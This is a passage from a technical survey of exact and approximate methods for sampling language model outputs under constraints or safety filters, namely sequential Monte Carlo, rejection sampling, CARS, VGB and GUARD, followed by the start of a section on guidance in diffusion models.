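where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. Suppose there are two tokens, an allowed one with probability 0.4 and a forbidden one with 0.6. The estimate is 1 in 16% of cases (no rejections), 0.5 in 24% (a rejection in the second round) and 0.2 in 60% (a rejection in the first). The average is 0.4, as it should be. SMC can use such noisy weights because independent, unbiased estimates keep Ẑ unbiased.

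Lipkin and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, using Llama 3.1 models with eight billion parameters. The table compares it with masking alone and with drawing ten whole texts, then discarding those that break the constraint. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the output is.

| Task | Base model | Masking | Ten whole texts, filtered | SMC, five particles |
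|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JSON documents | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Formal planning goals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Text patterns | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

SMC clearly beat masking on the first three tasks and matched it on the other two. Lipkin and colleagues attribute the ties to the exact masks used for molecules and patterns, which never allow a text that has no valid ending. An exact mask can still distort the distribution badly, as the A/B example shows, but the distortion wouldn't show up in these scores. Some of the gain on the first three tasks must come from dropping texts that had reached a dead end, since filtering whole texts achieved most of the gain for database queries. SMC took about three to five times as long as masking on those three tasks.

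Dang and colleagues aim to reduce the number of particles by using a better proposal. As in TRACE, they train a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. They combine it with a finite automaton that represents the constraint, which lets them compute the exact probability that the hidden Markov model will satisfy the constraint within the token limit. The proposal mixes the base model's next-token probabilities with those of the hidden Markov model conditioned on the constraint. The same calculation can supply V̂ for the weights.

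They compared this with ordinary masking, which is Loula and colleagues' set-up, and with a mask that also enforces the token limit. These are the accuracies on 500 database questions:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking with a token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov model did worst with one particle, when nothing corrects its errors, and best with four or more. With 500 questions, the standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. The gain from using several particles is much clearer than the gain from changing the proposal.

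On function calls in JSON, the largest hidden Markov model reached 70.5% accuracy with four particles, while masking reached 69.7% with 16. But the model made each token take ten times as long to generate, while masking adds very little time. If generation time grows in proportion to the number of particles, the largest model with four particles is slower than masking with 16. The smallest hidden Markov model only tripled the time per token, and with 16 particles it was almost as accurate as the largest (71.5% against 71.6%).

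Ahmed and colleagues, whose word-ban experiment gave the best evidence that masking acts too late, reweight whole texts once instead of at every token. Their method, locally constrained resampling, starts with a draft from the base model. For each position in the draft, it computes how likely every token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. Treating the positions as independent gives a simple distribution over texts close to the draft, and a logical circuit can condition this distribution exactly on the constraint. In their illustration, a draft that calls someone "full of" an expletive becomes "He's full time employed". The method then weights each revised text y, with its draft d, by

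w = p₀(y) · n(d | y) / ( p₀(d) · n(y | d, constraint) )

where n is the simple distribution around a text, and picks one revision in proportion to these weights. The factor n(d | y) is there because many drafts can lead to the same revision.

The reduction in toxicity was smaller over all prompts than over the toxic ones. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 14.3% to 12.5% with masking and to 11.0% with resampling. Ahmed and colleagues also report that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved every Sudoku puzzle in their test, while GPT-4o mini solved 45%. That result provides little evidence about sampling, because a Sudoku normally has one solution and a constraint that enforces the rules allows only that solution.

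The most recent application is in language teaching. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, make small models use a particular construction in conversation, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A short program roughly scores partial texts, for instance by looking for the word "enjoy", and a parser checks the finished text. This raised the success rate of a half-billion-parameter model from 58% to 98%. The best earlier result with prompting alone was 91%, from a model 140 times as large.

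McCurdy and colleagues return the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one in proportion to the weights. This is sensible when any correct sentence is acceptable, but the result isn't a sample from the target. In the A/B example with ten particles, this method would output B only if all ten began with B, which happens 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the target's rate.

### How many particles are enough

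Golowich and colleagues give two conditions under which SMC works with the base model as the proposal. First, at every step, no token may be more than C times as likely under the target as under the base model. Equivalently, a single token never multiplies V by more than C. Second, V̂ must be close to V on average at every length. They measure this with the chi-squared divergence between the target's partial texts and the distribution proportional to p₀(s)V̂(s), which comes to

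D = (average of V̂/V) × (average of V/V̂) − 1

with both averages taken over partial texts from the target. A constant factor in V̂ cancels. If V̂ is always within 10% of V, D is below 0.01, and if it is always within a factor of two, D is at most 0.56.

If D stays below a fixed limit at every length, then for texts of H steps

total variation distance ≤ √( H² · C · (1 + D) / N )

The number of particles therefore grows with the square of the length rather than exponentially. With C = 2, D = 1 and 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 still requires 400 million particles. This is far too many to use in practice, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for choosing the number of particles.

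D can be enormous if V̂ is far too low on a few texts that the target can produce, even very rare ones, and it is infinite if V̂ is zero on any of them. For such cases, Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound that uses the total probability of badly undervalued texts instead. Adding particles doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from these texts.

Even with a perfect V, the error depends on the length of the text. In their example, a base model writes random bits and the safety factor doubles for every 1, so each bit is a 1 with probability 2/3 under the target. With the base model as proposal and the exact V as twist, the proportion of ones is 50% with one particle, 58.3% with two and 65.1% with ten. With N particles, the shortfall is about 0.15/N. In a text of 10,000 bits, ten particles give about 150 too few ones, which is three standard deviations, and the total variation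 distance from the target is about 0.9. In general, for a text of length H, this distance stays small only if N is at least on the order of √H.

This happens because weights are normalised within the population. A particle that has just written a 1 has weight 2, but it gains little if most of the others have also written a 1. Groups with many ones should count for more as a whole, but resampling to a fixed N removes that difference.

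A variant with rejection avoids this. Pick a random particle from the previous step, extend it with a token from the base model, and keep the result with probability V̂(st)/(ηV̂(s)), where η is at least as large as any one-step rise in V̂. Repeat until there are N new particles. In the example with η = 2, the sampler keeps every 1 and half of the zeros, so exactly two thirds of the bits are ones for any N. The decision to keep a particle no longer depends on the others. The bound for this variant is

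total variation distance ≤ (1/√N) · Σ √D(h), summed over all steps h

which is zero for a perfect V. The expected work is proportional to NHη. With one particle, the method is ordinary token-by-token guidance, which is exact if V̂ is.

Golowich and colleagues also use the identity for Ẑ to correct entire runs. They accept a run with probability proportional to its Ẑ and otherwise start again. With two particles in the A/B example, accepting with probability Ẑ gives B exactly 0.99% of the time and takes two runs on average. They prove that if V̂ is always within a constant factor of V, the number of particles needs to grow only slightly faster than H and logarithmically with the required accuracy. A system could refuse instead of starting again, as it could with a single masked text.

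Their last theorem is a lower bound for methods without lookahead, which choose the particles at each step without using values from later steps. SMC and the rejection variant are both methods of this kind. If C is 2 and V̂ is always within a factor of 20 of V, no such method using only log H / (4 log log H) particles can come within a distance of 1/3 of the target on all sufficiently long texts. The required number of particles therefore grows with length, but the bound grows extremely slowly and is only about one particle for 10,000 tokens. It remains an open question how far this bound can be raised or the upper bounds lowered. A method that can delete tokens, such as the VGB algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, can use later values to undo earlier choices.

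### Errors that compound

A month earlier, Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, had reached what looks like a much more pessimistic result. They measure the error of V̂ at each step, by how far it departs from the averaging rule. At every partial text, V̂(s) must be within a factor of 1 + ε of m̂(s), the average of V̂ over the base model's next steps. They also assume that V̂ never rises or falls by more than a factor of L in one step. For T steps and a total variation distance of at most δ, it is enough to have

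N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

particles, with the base model as the proposal. The cost grows exponentially with length unless ε is about 1/T or smaller. With T = 100, the exponential factor is about 4 × 10²⁴ for ε = 0.1, but only about 370 for ε = 0.01.

A better algorithm can't avoid this in the worst case. Zhu and Lu prove that any method that learns about the base model only by sampling from it, and can look up V̂ for any partial text, needs time proportional to at least (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get within 1/3 of the target. The exponent in the upper bound is nine times larger, so the two bounds are far apart. For ε = 0.1 and T = 100, the lower bound is about 600, up to an unknown constant factor.

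They also show that token-by-token guidance with a single text has an error of at most 2Tε. For this bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, ε would have to be at most 0.00005.

The two papers are consistent because they limit different errors. A 10% error at each step can compound, and after 100 steps V̂ may be wrong by a factor of nearly 14,000. Golowich and colleagues rule this out by assuming that V̂ is close to V at every length. If the errors compound, D can become exponentially large, and so can their bound on the number of particles.

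In the opposite case, errors at each step don't build up. Suppose V̂ is 10% too high at every odd length and exact at every even length. The averaging rule fails by 10% at every step, so Zhu and Lu's formula includes the factor of 4 × 10²⁴. But all particles have the same length at any time, so the error cancels when SMC resamples, D is zero, and the wrong values do no harm.

Which case applies depends partly on how V̂ was trained. Zhu and Lu point out that fitting V̂ to the results of finished texts directly controls its distance from V, while training each value to match the next ones controls the error at each step. The second approach needs very small errors if the text is long. Both papers make assumptions that are not easy to check for a real value model, because they involve averages over texts that nobody can list.

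Zhu and Lu's limit on how fast V̂ can fall also excludes hard constraints, for which V̂ drops to zero as soon as a text becomes unacceptable. Golowich and colleagues' first condition limits only how fast V can rise. Rises usually matter more for safety, because on a hostile prompt one unlikely token, such as the first word of a refusal, may raise V enormously.

### How SMC fails

Resampling can only copy texts that the proposal has drawn. Suppose that on a hostile prompt every safe answer begins with a refusal, and the base model produces that refusal with probability 1 in 10,000. With 32 particles and the base model as proposal, 99.7% of runs never contain a refusal. If V̂ is accurate, all the weights in those runs are close to zero, but dividing by their sum rescales them to add up to 1, and the sampler continues with the least bad of the unsafe texts. In this example, the theorem's C is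 10,000.

With a hard constraint, such a run ends with no acceptable text, and the system has to refuse or try again. With an imperfect filter, it may end with a text that the filter wrongly accepts. Ẑ is very small in these runs, which gives some warning. But Ẑ can also be small because the run was unlucky, since an unbiased estimate of a rare event's probability is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. A guided proposal is the better remedy because it can raise the probability of the refusal's first word before the sampler draws. This works only if the sampler includes that word among the candidates it scores and V̂ gives it a high value.

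Repeated resampling also reduces variety. Each round drops some particles and copies others, so after enough rounds all N texts continue the same earlier partial text. This happens even with equal weights, after about 2N rounds by a standard result from population genetics. Ten particles that resample at every token therefore typically differ only in about their last 20 tokens. Uneven weights speed up the process.

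Suppose an opening leads to harmful instructions, but V̂ doesn't detect this until token 50. By then all ten particles probably share the opening, and SMC can only select among continuations of it. Token-by-token guidance has the same weakness, but SMC returns ten texts, which can give the false impression that it explored ten alternatives. Because these texts share an opening, they are also a poor set of candidates for a second filter.

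Resampling only when the effective sample size is low preserves more ancestors, and so does running several small populations independently. Neither helps if the proposal almost never produces a safe opening.

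## Exact sampling and what it costs

Papers in this field use "exact" for different guarantees. With rejection sampling and a refinement of it called CARS, every output follows the target distribution π, however briefly the sampler has run. Other samplers only converge to π. Markov chain samplers, including VGB, do so as they run longer, SMC as it uses more particles, and ASAp as it collects more samples. Any finite run leaves some error, which the user usually can't measure. A third group of methods is exact only for a substitute model. TRACE computes exact lookahead values for a hidden Markov model, and GUARD samples exactly from a fine-tuned model conditioned on the constraint, so their accuracy depends on how good the substitute is.

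### Rejection sampling

With a hard constraint, rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the base model until one passes. The probability that the first n − 1 draws fail and the next one is an acceptable output x is (1 − Z)ⁿ⁻¹ p₀(x). Adding this up over all n gives p₀(x)/Z, which is π(x). The sampler never has to compute Z, but Z determines the cost, because the average number of draws is

1/Z

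In the A/B example, exact sampling takes 1.98 draws on average. If only one output in a million is acceptable, it takes a million draws on average, and about 5% of runs need more than three million.

Even ordinary formatting rules can require many draws per valid output. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write test scripts for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar, which implies about 250 draws per valid script.

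With a soft safety factor, the sampler keeps an output with probability φ(x)/φₘₐₓ, where φₘₐₓ is the maximum of φ, and it takes φₘₐₓ/Z draws on average to get one accepted output. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and nearly all outputs have a reward of 0.5, that is about 148 draws. If the reward has no upper limit, there is no valid φₘₐₓ and plain rejection sampling is impossible.

Plain rejection is slow because it checks a text only after the text is finished. Suppose the base model writes 30 random bits and the constraint requires all of them to be 1. Plain rejection needs about a billion draws on average, while a sampler that checks each bit as the model writes it needs two tries per bit, or 60 in total. Rohatgi and colleagues express this difference through two ratios. The work required for plain rejection depends on how much the target raises the probability of a whole text,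 here by a factor of 2³⁰, while the work required to sample with a perfect V depends on how much the target raises the probability of a single token, here by a factor of 2.

Z is small on hostile prompts, so rejection sampling needs the most draws there. On the earlier hostile prompt, where Z is about 0.011, it needs 91 draws on average instead of one, and 91% of the exact samples it returns are unsafe.

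A deployer can instead cap the number of draws and refuse when none passes. The cap doesn't bias the answers that do appear, because every accepted output still follows π. It only changes how often there is an answer. With a cap of 100 draws:

| Z | Average draws | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically none |
| 0.01 | 63 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 99.99% |

A cap of 100 still lets an attacker make the system do up to 100 times its normal work per query. A cap of two or three limits this to two or three times the normal work and, as the refusal calculations showed, is also much safer when the filter is imperfect.

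### Remembering dead ends

Plain rejection can repeat the same failure many times. If a model often starts a database query with "Sure, here is", which the grammar doesn't allow, the sampler will keep drawing and discarding texts with that opening.

ASAp (2024) was an early attempt to learn from such failures. It starts as ordinary masking, with V̂ = 1 for every text that still has a valid ending. After each output, it subtracts the probability of the forbidden continuations it found, so V̂ falls towards V on the texts it has visited. The next output uses the corrected values.

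ASAp can skew its samples by correcting some branches before others. Suppose the first token is E or F with equal probability, and in either case the mask removes 99% of the probability at the next step. Masking is exact here because it removes the same share from both branches. If the first output begins with E, ASAp lowers V̂(E) to 0.01 but leaves V̂(F) at 1, so the next output begins with F 99% of the time. Sampling an output that begins with F then restores the balance. But a long text has new branches at every token, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than 100 samples from masking.

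Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, keep the memory and drop the masking. Their method, CARS, first appeared in 2025. It stores every opening that it has found to be invalid, and for each partial text s on the way to one, it keeps a number v(s), the probability that the base model will continue from s without running into any stored opening. It draws the next token with probability

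p₀(t | s) · v(st) / v(s)

At the start, nothing is stored and v is 1 everywhere, so CARS samples from the base model. Later, v lies between the true V and 1. It satisfies the averaging rule exactly, so sampling with it gives the base model conditioned on avoiding the stored openings. All acceptable texts can still be sampled, in their original proportions. If the finished text is invalid, CARS discards it and starts again, as in plain rejection.

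That last step makes CARS exact, whereas ASAp is not. Suppose the first draw in the example with E and F begins with E and fails. CARS lowers v(E) to 0.01, so the next draw begins with F 99% of the time. But 99% of the draws that begin with F fail, so an accepted text is still equally likely to begin with E or F. Once a draw has gone through each branch, v equals V and every further draw passes. CARS therefore needs at most three draws to produce its first acceptable text, while plain rejection needs 100 on average.

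Most of the gain comes from storing more than the failed opening. Parys and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as "1+0+1". Suppose the model writes "0++". An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, rules out only this opening, which has probability 0.09. CARS uses the grammar checker to find all the illegal tokens at each position the draw passed through, including the start, and rules out 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.64 of the probability. It does this after successful draws too. Parys and colleagues prove that the acceptance rate never falls and that the expected amount of probability removed per draw never rises. A user can therefore stop updating the store once new draws remove little, and the samples remain exact.

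"Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling" (CARS) compares how many complete texts each exact method had to draw. The tasks were to generate XML documents for testing software, molecules written as text, and database queries that answer a question. One simplified version of CARS rules out only illegal first tokens.

| Method | Draws for 100 XML documents | Draws for 100 molecules | Draws per database query |
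|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | over 2,000 | 793 | 2.06 |
| Adaptive rejection | over 2,000 | 220 | 1.39 |
| First token only | 893 | 765 | 1.86 |
| CARS | 440 | 183 | 1.11 |

On database queries, CARS needed 11% more draws than masking and gave the right answer 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. The other exact methods scored between 57.3% and 57.6%, as expected, since they all sample from the same distribution. SMC with ten particles scored 56.7%, a difference from the exact methods that is within the noise, but it needed ten texts per query. An exact sampler is the better choice when the base model follows the rule half of the time.

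CARS did much worse on SQLite scripts when the prompt included the grammar. None of the exact methods produced 100 valid scripts in 2,000 draws from the Qwen models. With Llama, only the first-token version succeeded, which is odd, because CARS rules out everything that version does and more. Parys and colleagues say that CARS struggles when invalid texts don't begin the same way. If the rule is that the 20th token must be a particular word, each failed draw rules out only one of a vast number of paths.

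Many safety constraints rely on a classifier that judges only finished texts. Such a classifier can't identify the illegal tokens at each position, so CARS can store only the rejected text itself. Sampling remains exact, but a single long text has almost no probability, so excluding it barely raises the acceptance rate, and the expected number of draws per accepted text goes back to roughly 1/Z. The stored openings also apply only to the prompt that produced them, so they help far more when drawing 1,000 samples from one prompt than when answering 1,000 prompts once each.

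### Revising a finished text

A Markov chain sampler begins with an acceptable text and keeps proposing changes to it. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generate the first text x with masking. At each step they cut the current text at a random position, regenerate the rest with masking to get a proposal y, and replace x by y with probability

min( 1, p₀(y) q(x | y) / ( p₀(x) q(y | x) ) )

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It compares the target probabilities of two texts, so Z cancels. If the sampler doesn't replace x, it keeps x for another step. Every text along the way satisfies the constraint, and the distribution converges to π as long as there is always some chance of regenerating the whole text.

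The simplest version regenerates the whole text every time. A masked sample y has probability p₀(y)/M(y), where M(y) is the product of the surviving masses, so the rule reduces to

min( 1, M(y) / M(x) )

In the A/B example, M is 1 for texts that begin with A and 0.01 for acceptable texts that begin with B. If the current text is a B text and the sampler draws an A text, it always switches to the new text. In the reverse case, it switches only 1% of the time. The share of B texts falls from 50% to 25% after one step, 2.4% after five and 1.03% after ten, against a target of 0.99%.

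A standard result for chains of this type limits the total variation distance after k steps to

(1 − Z/Mₘₐₓ)ᵏ

where Mₘₐₓ is the largest M of any acceptable text, provided every masked run finishes. The number of steps therefore grows with Mₘₐₓ/Z. When the only rule is the opening brace from the earlier example, M and Z are both 0.1 and the first masked sample is already exact, while plain rejection needs ten draws. But if some acceptable text never meets the mask, Mₘₐₓ is 1, and the bound requires at least as much work as rejection. In the A/B example, rejection gives an exact sample after two draws on average, and ten steps of the chain still leave a small error.

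In the experiments, ten steps reduced the measured KL divergence by a factor of about 5 compared with masking when the chain regenerated whole texts, and by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 when it kept part of the text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues were surprised that regenerating whole texts converged fastest. These factors are hard to interpret because the measure compares 100 samples with the base model instead of the target, since Z is unknown. If all 100 samples differ, the measure depends only on their average log-probability under the base model, so a sampler that favours likely texts too strongly could also score well.

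The practical test was fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many mutated inputs. Good starting inputs are valid and varied, so that they reach different parts of the code. After an hour of fuzzing SQLite, inputs from masking had reached 28.3% of the program's branches, inputs from ASAp 29.9%, and inputs from the best ten-step chain 33.7%. That chain was more likely to cut where the model was uncertain. Sampling more accurately than masking evidently helped, but among the three versions of the chain, the more accurate ones (those with lower measured divergence) had slightly lower coverage.

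This approach also needs a constraint that a mask can enforce. If the constraint is instead a classifier for finished texts, the proposals come from the base model, and most of them fail. The chain then needs rejection sampling to find its first acceptable text, which would already be an exact sample.

### Deleting tokens during generation

Rohatgi and colleagues' VGB algorithm combines a Markov chain with an estimate V̂ of the lookahead value. It treats generation as a walk on a tree. The root is the empty text, each partial text branches into its one-token extensions, and the leaves are the complete texts. Ordinary generation only moves away from the root, but VGB can also move back by deleting the last token.

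From a partial text s, the walk chooses among these moves:

- add token t, with weight p₀(t | s) · V̂(st)
- delete the last token of s, with weight V̂(s)

The walk rescales the weights to sum to one and draws a move. It cannot delete from the empty text or add to a complete one. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half instead of moving. Without these pauses, it would alternate between texts of even and odd length and never settle into a fixed distribution.

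The weights for adding tokens are the same as in token-by-token guidance, so only the deletion is new. If V̂ drops after a token, the resulting text has a low deletion weight, but its extensions usually have even lower weights. If V̂ is lower for the extensions than it was for s, the walk tends to delete the last token. VGB can therefore use a V̂ that drops one token after a mistake.

### Why the complete texts have the right distribution

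Multiplying all the weights at each text s by p₀(s) doesn't change the probabilities of the moves. The weight for adding t at s becomes p₀(st)V̂(st), and so does the weight for deleting t at st. Each connection in the tree therefore has the same weight in both directions. For a walk of this type, the long-run share of time spent at any text is proportional to the sum of the weights of its connections.

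A complete text x is connected only to the text without its last token, and the connection has weight p₀(x)V̂(x). If the sampler uses the true safety factor for complete texts, this weight is p₀(x)φ(x), so the long-run distribution among complete texts is exactly π. Errors in V̂ at partial texts change how long the walk spends there and how fast it converges, but they don't change the long-run proportions of complete texts.

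The A/B example shows this with a V̂ that contains no information. Let V̂ be 1 for both A and B, as in masking, and suppose each text ends after one more step.

| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.5 |
| Start to B | 0.5 |
| A to its complete texts | 0.5 |
| B to its acceptable complete texts | 0.005 |

The walk enters B as often as A, but at B the weight for going back is 100 times the weight for going on, so the walk nearly always deletes B. In the long run, texts that begin with B account for 0.005/0.505 = 0.99% of the time the walk spends at complete texts, which matches their share in the target distribution. With masking and the same V̂, 50% of the sampled texts begin with B.

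### Running time and assumptions

The main theorem assumes that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V at every partial text, and that the sampler knows φ for complete texts. For texts of H tokens, the number of steps needed to get within a total variation distance δ of the target is then, up to logarithmic factors,

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

Sampling with an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two takes 16 times as many steps as sampling with a perfect one. With token-by-token guidance, the same error could ruin the output, and extra computation wouldn't help.

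The walk may be at a partial text when it stops. With a perfect V̂, the connections at each length have a total weight of Z, so the walk spends only 1/(2H) of its time at complete texts. The theorem guarantees at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). The sampler has to repeat the walk until it ends at a complete text, which brings the total to about H³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that longer pauses at complete texts would reduce this to H², and they suspect that algorithms like VGB can't do better.

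For 1,000 tokens, H² is a million steps, ignoring constant factors, while ordinary generation takes 1,000. Plain rejection takes H/Z steps, so VGB with the longer pauses is faster only when 1/Z is well above H, which means the base model rarely satisfies the constraint. Treating blocks of tokens as single moves shortens the walk, but the sampler can't list all possible blocks and has to find good ones by rejection.

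A learned V̂ is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of V everywhere. The second theorem needs only averages: V̂/V and V/V̂, averaged over partial texts from the target, must both be at most 1 + ε at every length. These are the same two averages that appear in D, the error measure for SMC. This theorem doesn't require φ either. In return, the number of steps grows with H⁵, and the guarantee is much weaker. Except for outputs with a total target probability of δ, VGB produces each output at least 1/K times as often as the target does, where

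K = 48 H (1 + ε)² / δ

With 100 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, K is 192,000. Also, the guarantee limits how rare a good output can become but not how common a bad one can become, which is what matters for safety. A final check with the true φ would still be necessary.

### Tests of VGB

The version that Rohatgi and colleagues tested stops at the first complete text it reaches, which saves time but can bias the output. In the A/B example with V̂ = 1, it would return a text beginning with B 1.9% of the time, which is twice the target's share but still far better than masking.

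In the example with the letters a, b and c, using a trained V̂, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-by-token guidance, and the advantage grew with length. On the checksum task, VGB found valid strings faster than guidance did, even though it deletes tokens, because guidance had to restart after each failure. With a small language model writing balanced brackets, no tested setting of best-of-N or rejection on blocks of tokens beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

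The most realistic test asked Qwen2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function. Both methods checked the final output, so every test case was valid, and the comparison is about proportions. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 samples each:

| Measure | VGB | Token-by-token guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of lengths | 69.8 | 92.2 |
| Share of distinct test cases | 37.4% | 37.0% |

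The standard errors for the length measure are 8.0 and 6.6, so the difference is about two standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Guidance was slightly better on the types of objects in the test cases, but that difference was within the noise. Rohatgi and colleagues think some lengths are harder to get right than others, and that guidance therefore favours the easier ones.

Another test, which needed no trained value model, was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The true V is smaller when more tokens remain, so Rohatgi and colleagues set V̂ for legal texts to αⁿ rather than 1, where n is the number of remaining tokens and α is a constant below 1. In masking, α has no effect because it cancels between candidates, but in VGB it controls how often the walk deletes tokens. Over a wide range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's texts more coherent than those from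 masking, and another language model assigned them higher probability. A word ban for safety has the same structure, so this result is more relevant to deployed filters than the results on synthetic tasks. VGB generally took more computation than guidance, and the tests involved short texts and small models.

### A trained proposal with a final filter

All these methods need extra computation for every output. Training a model to produce the target distribution directly would move that computation into a single training run. Kim and colleagues show that this can't be the whole solution, because fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so a fine-tuned model can always break a hard constraint. Masking does produce exact zeros, but it distorts the distribution.

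Their impossibility theorem based on logic puzzles shows that no cleverer design works for every constraint. The proof also gives a slightly stronger result. If P ≠ NP, then for some constraints no efficient left-to-right model can produce even the right set of texts, let alone in the right proportions. The theorem covers the worst case, and nobody has shown that typical safety filters are this hard. But even for a ban on one word, Kim and colleagues know of no left-to-right model that matches the target, unless the base model is very simple, such as one that looks only at the last few words.

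Their method, GUARD, trains a model q to approximate the target and then draws from q until an output passes the filter. The filter guarantees the constraint. Let A be the share of q's outputs that pass, and let g be the distribution of the outputs that GUARD returns. For acceptable texts, g(x) = q(x)/A. Taking logarithms and averaging over the target gives

KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ g) − log A

Training tries to reduce the left side. On the right, the first term is the remaining distortion, and the second grows with the average number of draws GUARD needs, 1/A. Neither term can be negative, so a small KL(π ‖ q) guarantees a small distortion and a high acceptance rate. Using the base model as q gives plain rejection sampling, with no distortion and a second term of −log Z.

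Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two constraints that the base model rarely satisfies. In one, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". In the other, GPT-2 had to continue a sad story opening so that a classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98 for joy.

| Task | Acceptance, base model | Acceptance, GUARD | Draws per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 |
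| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 |

On the first task, GUARD had a KL(π ‖ g) of 0.633 nats and a −log A of 0.88, compared with 0 and 6.1 respectively for plain rejection. GUARD uses about 433 fewer draws per output than plain rejection, so it makes up for the 800,000 draws used in training after about 1,850 outputs, not counting the compute for the training updates.

Prompting raised the acceptance rate with less compute, but it changed the texts much more. When the prompt asked for the word "amazing", the model tended to put it near the beginning, while in the target distribution its position is spread fairly evenly through the text. The prompted texts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.49, against 0.37 for both GUARD and the target. A system prompt that asks for safe answers, followed by a filter, could distort a model's output in the same way.

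Kim and colleagues describe GUARD's distortion as minimal, and the similarity scores support this, but the KL figure alone would allow much more distortion. KL(π ‖ g) rises sharply when GUARD misses outputs that the target produces, but only slightly when it adds outputs that the target doesn't. A value of 0.633 is compatible with 47% of GUARD's outputs being texts that the target almost never produces. All of these texts would pass the filter, but if the filter has gaps, they could include some that it should have rejected.

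More computation can bring g closer to π. Kim and colleagues started from a deliberately poor q and measured only the position of the word "amazing" in the text. A Markov chain with proposals from GUARD needed ten times the computation to halve the divergence. Quasi-rejection sampling, which also rejects some acceptable texts that q produces too often, needed 1.36 times the computation. To reduce the divergence by 90%, the chain needed 50 times the computation and quasi-rejection sampling almost ten times. If we can compute a text's probability under both models, rejecting over-represented texts seems to be the better correction.

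Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model produce prohibited content), but they didn't test a safety constraint. The happy-ending model was trained and tested on five story openings. An attacker would look for prompts unlike those in training. On such prompts, q may be no better than the base model, and the number of draws could rise back towards 1/Z.

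## Guidance in diffusion models

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a clean picture remains. Guidance applies a safety factor by adding a term to the direction of each step. The normalising constant Z drops out of this term, but calculating the term exactly still requires an average over all the clean pictures that the noisy one could turn into. Practical methods replace this average with something easier to compute.

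### Removing noise along the score

Take a clean output x, such as a list of pixel values, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. Call the result y. From many such pairs, a diffusion model learns the denoiser D(y), which is the average of the clean outputs that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is. Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, use a standard identity, Tweedie's formula, to connect the denoiser to a gradient:

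D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

Here p(y) is the density of noisy outputs at noise level σ. The gradient ∇ log p(y) is called the score, and it points in the direction of fastest increase in log density. It is unrelated to a classifier's score.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from almost pure noise and lowers σ step by step, each time moving y part of the way towards D(y). For example, if σ falls from 10 to 8, a common deterministic sampler makes the new y a mixture of 20% D(y) and 80% y. Other samplers also add fresh noise at every step. With an exact denoiser and small enough steps, both kinds reproduce the distribution of the training data.

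The score doesn't depend on a normalising constant. If a density is f(y)/Z, its logarithm is log f(y) − log Z, and the second term has gradient zero because Z is the same for every y.

### Where the constant returns

To sample from the target, the sampler needs the score of the target's noisy version at every noise level. Adding noise to π gives the density

π(y) = p(y) V(y) / Z

where V(y) is the average of the safety factor φ over the clean outputs that could have produced y. This is the lookahead value again, with a noisy picture in place of a partial text. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

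∇ log π(y) = ∇ log p(y) + ∇ log V(y)

Z no longer appears, but V(y) is also a normalising constant, for the distribution of clean outputs given y multiplied by φ. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, write the guidance term in the same form, as the gradient of the logarithm of a Doob h-function, so the term is the counterpart of the next-token identity for text.

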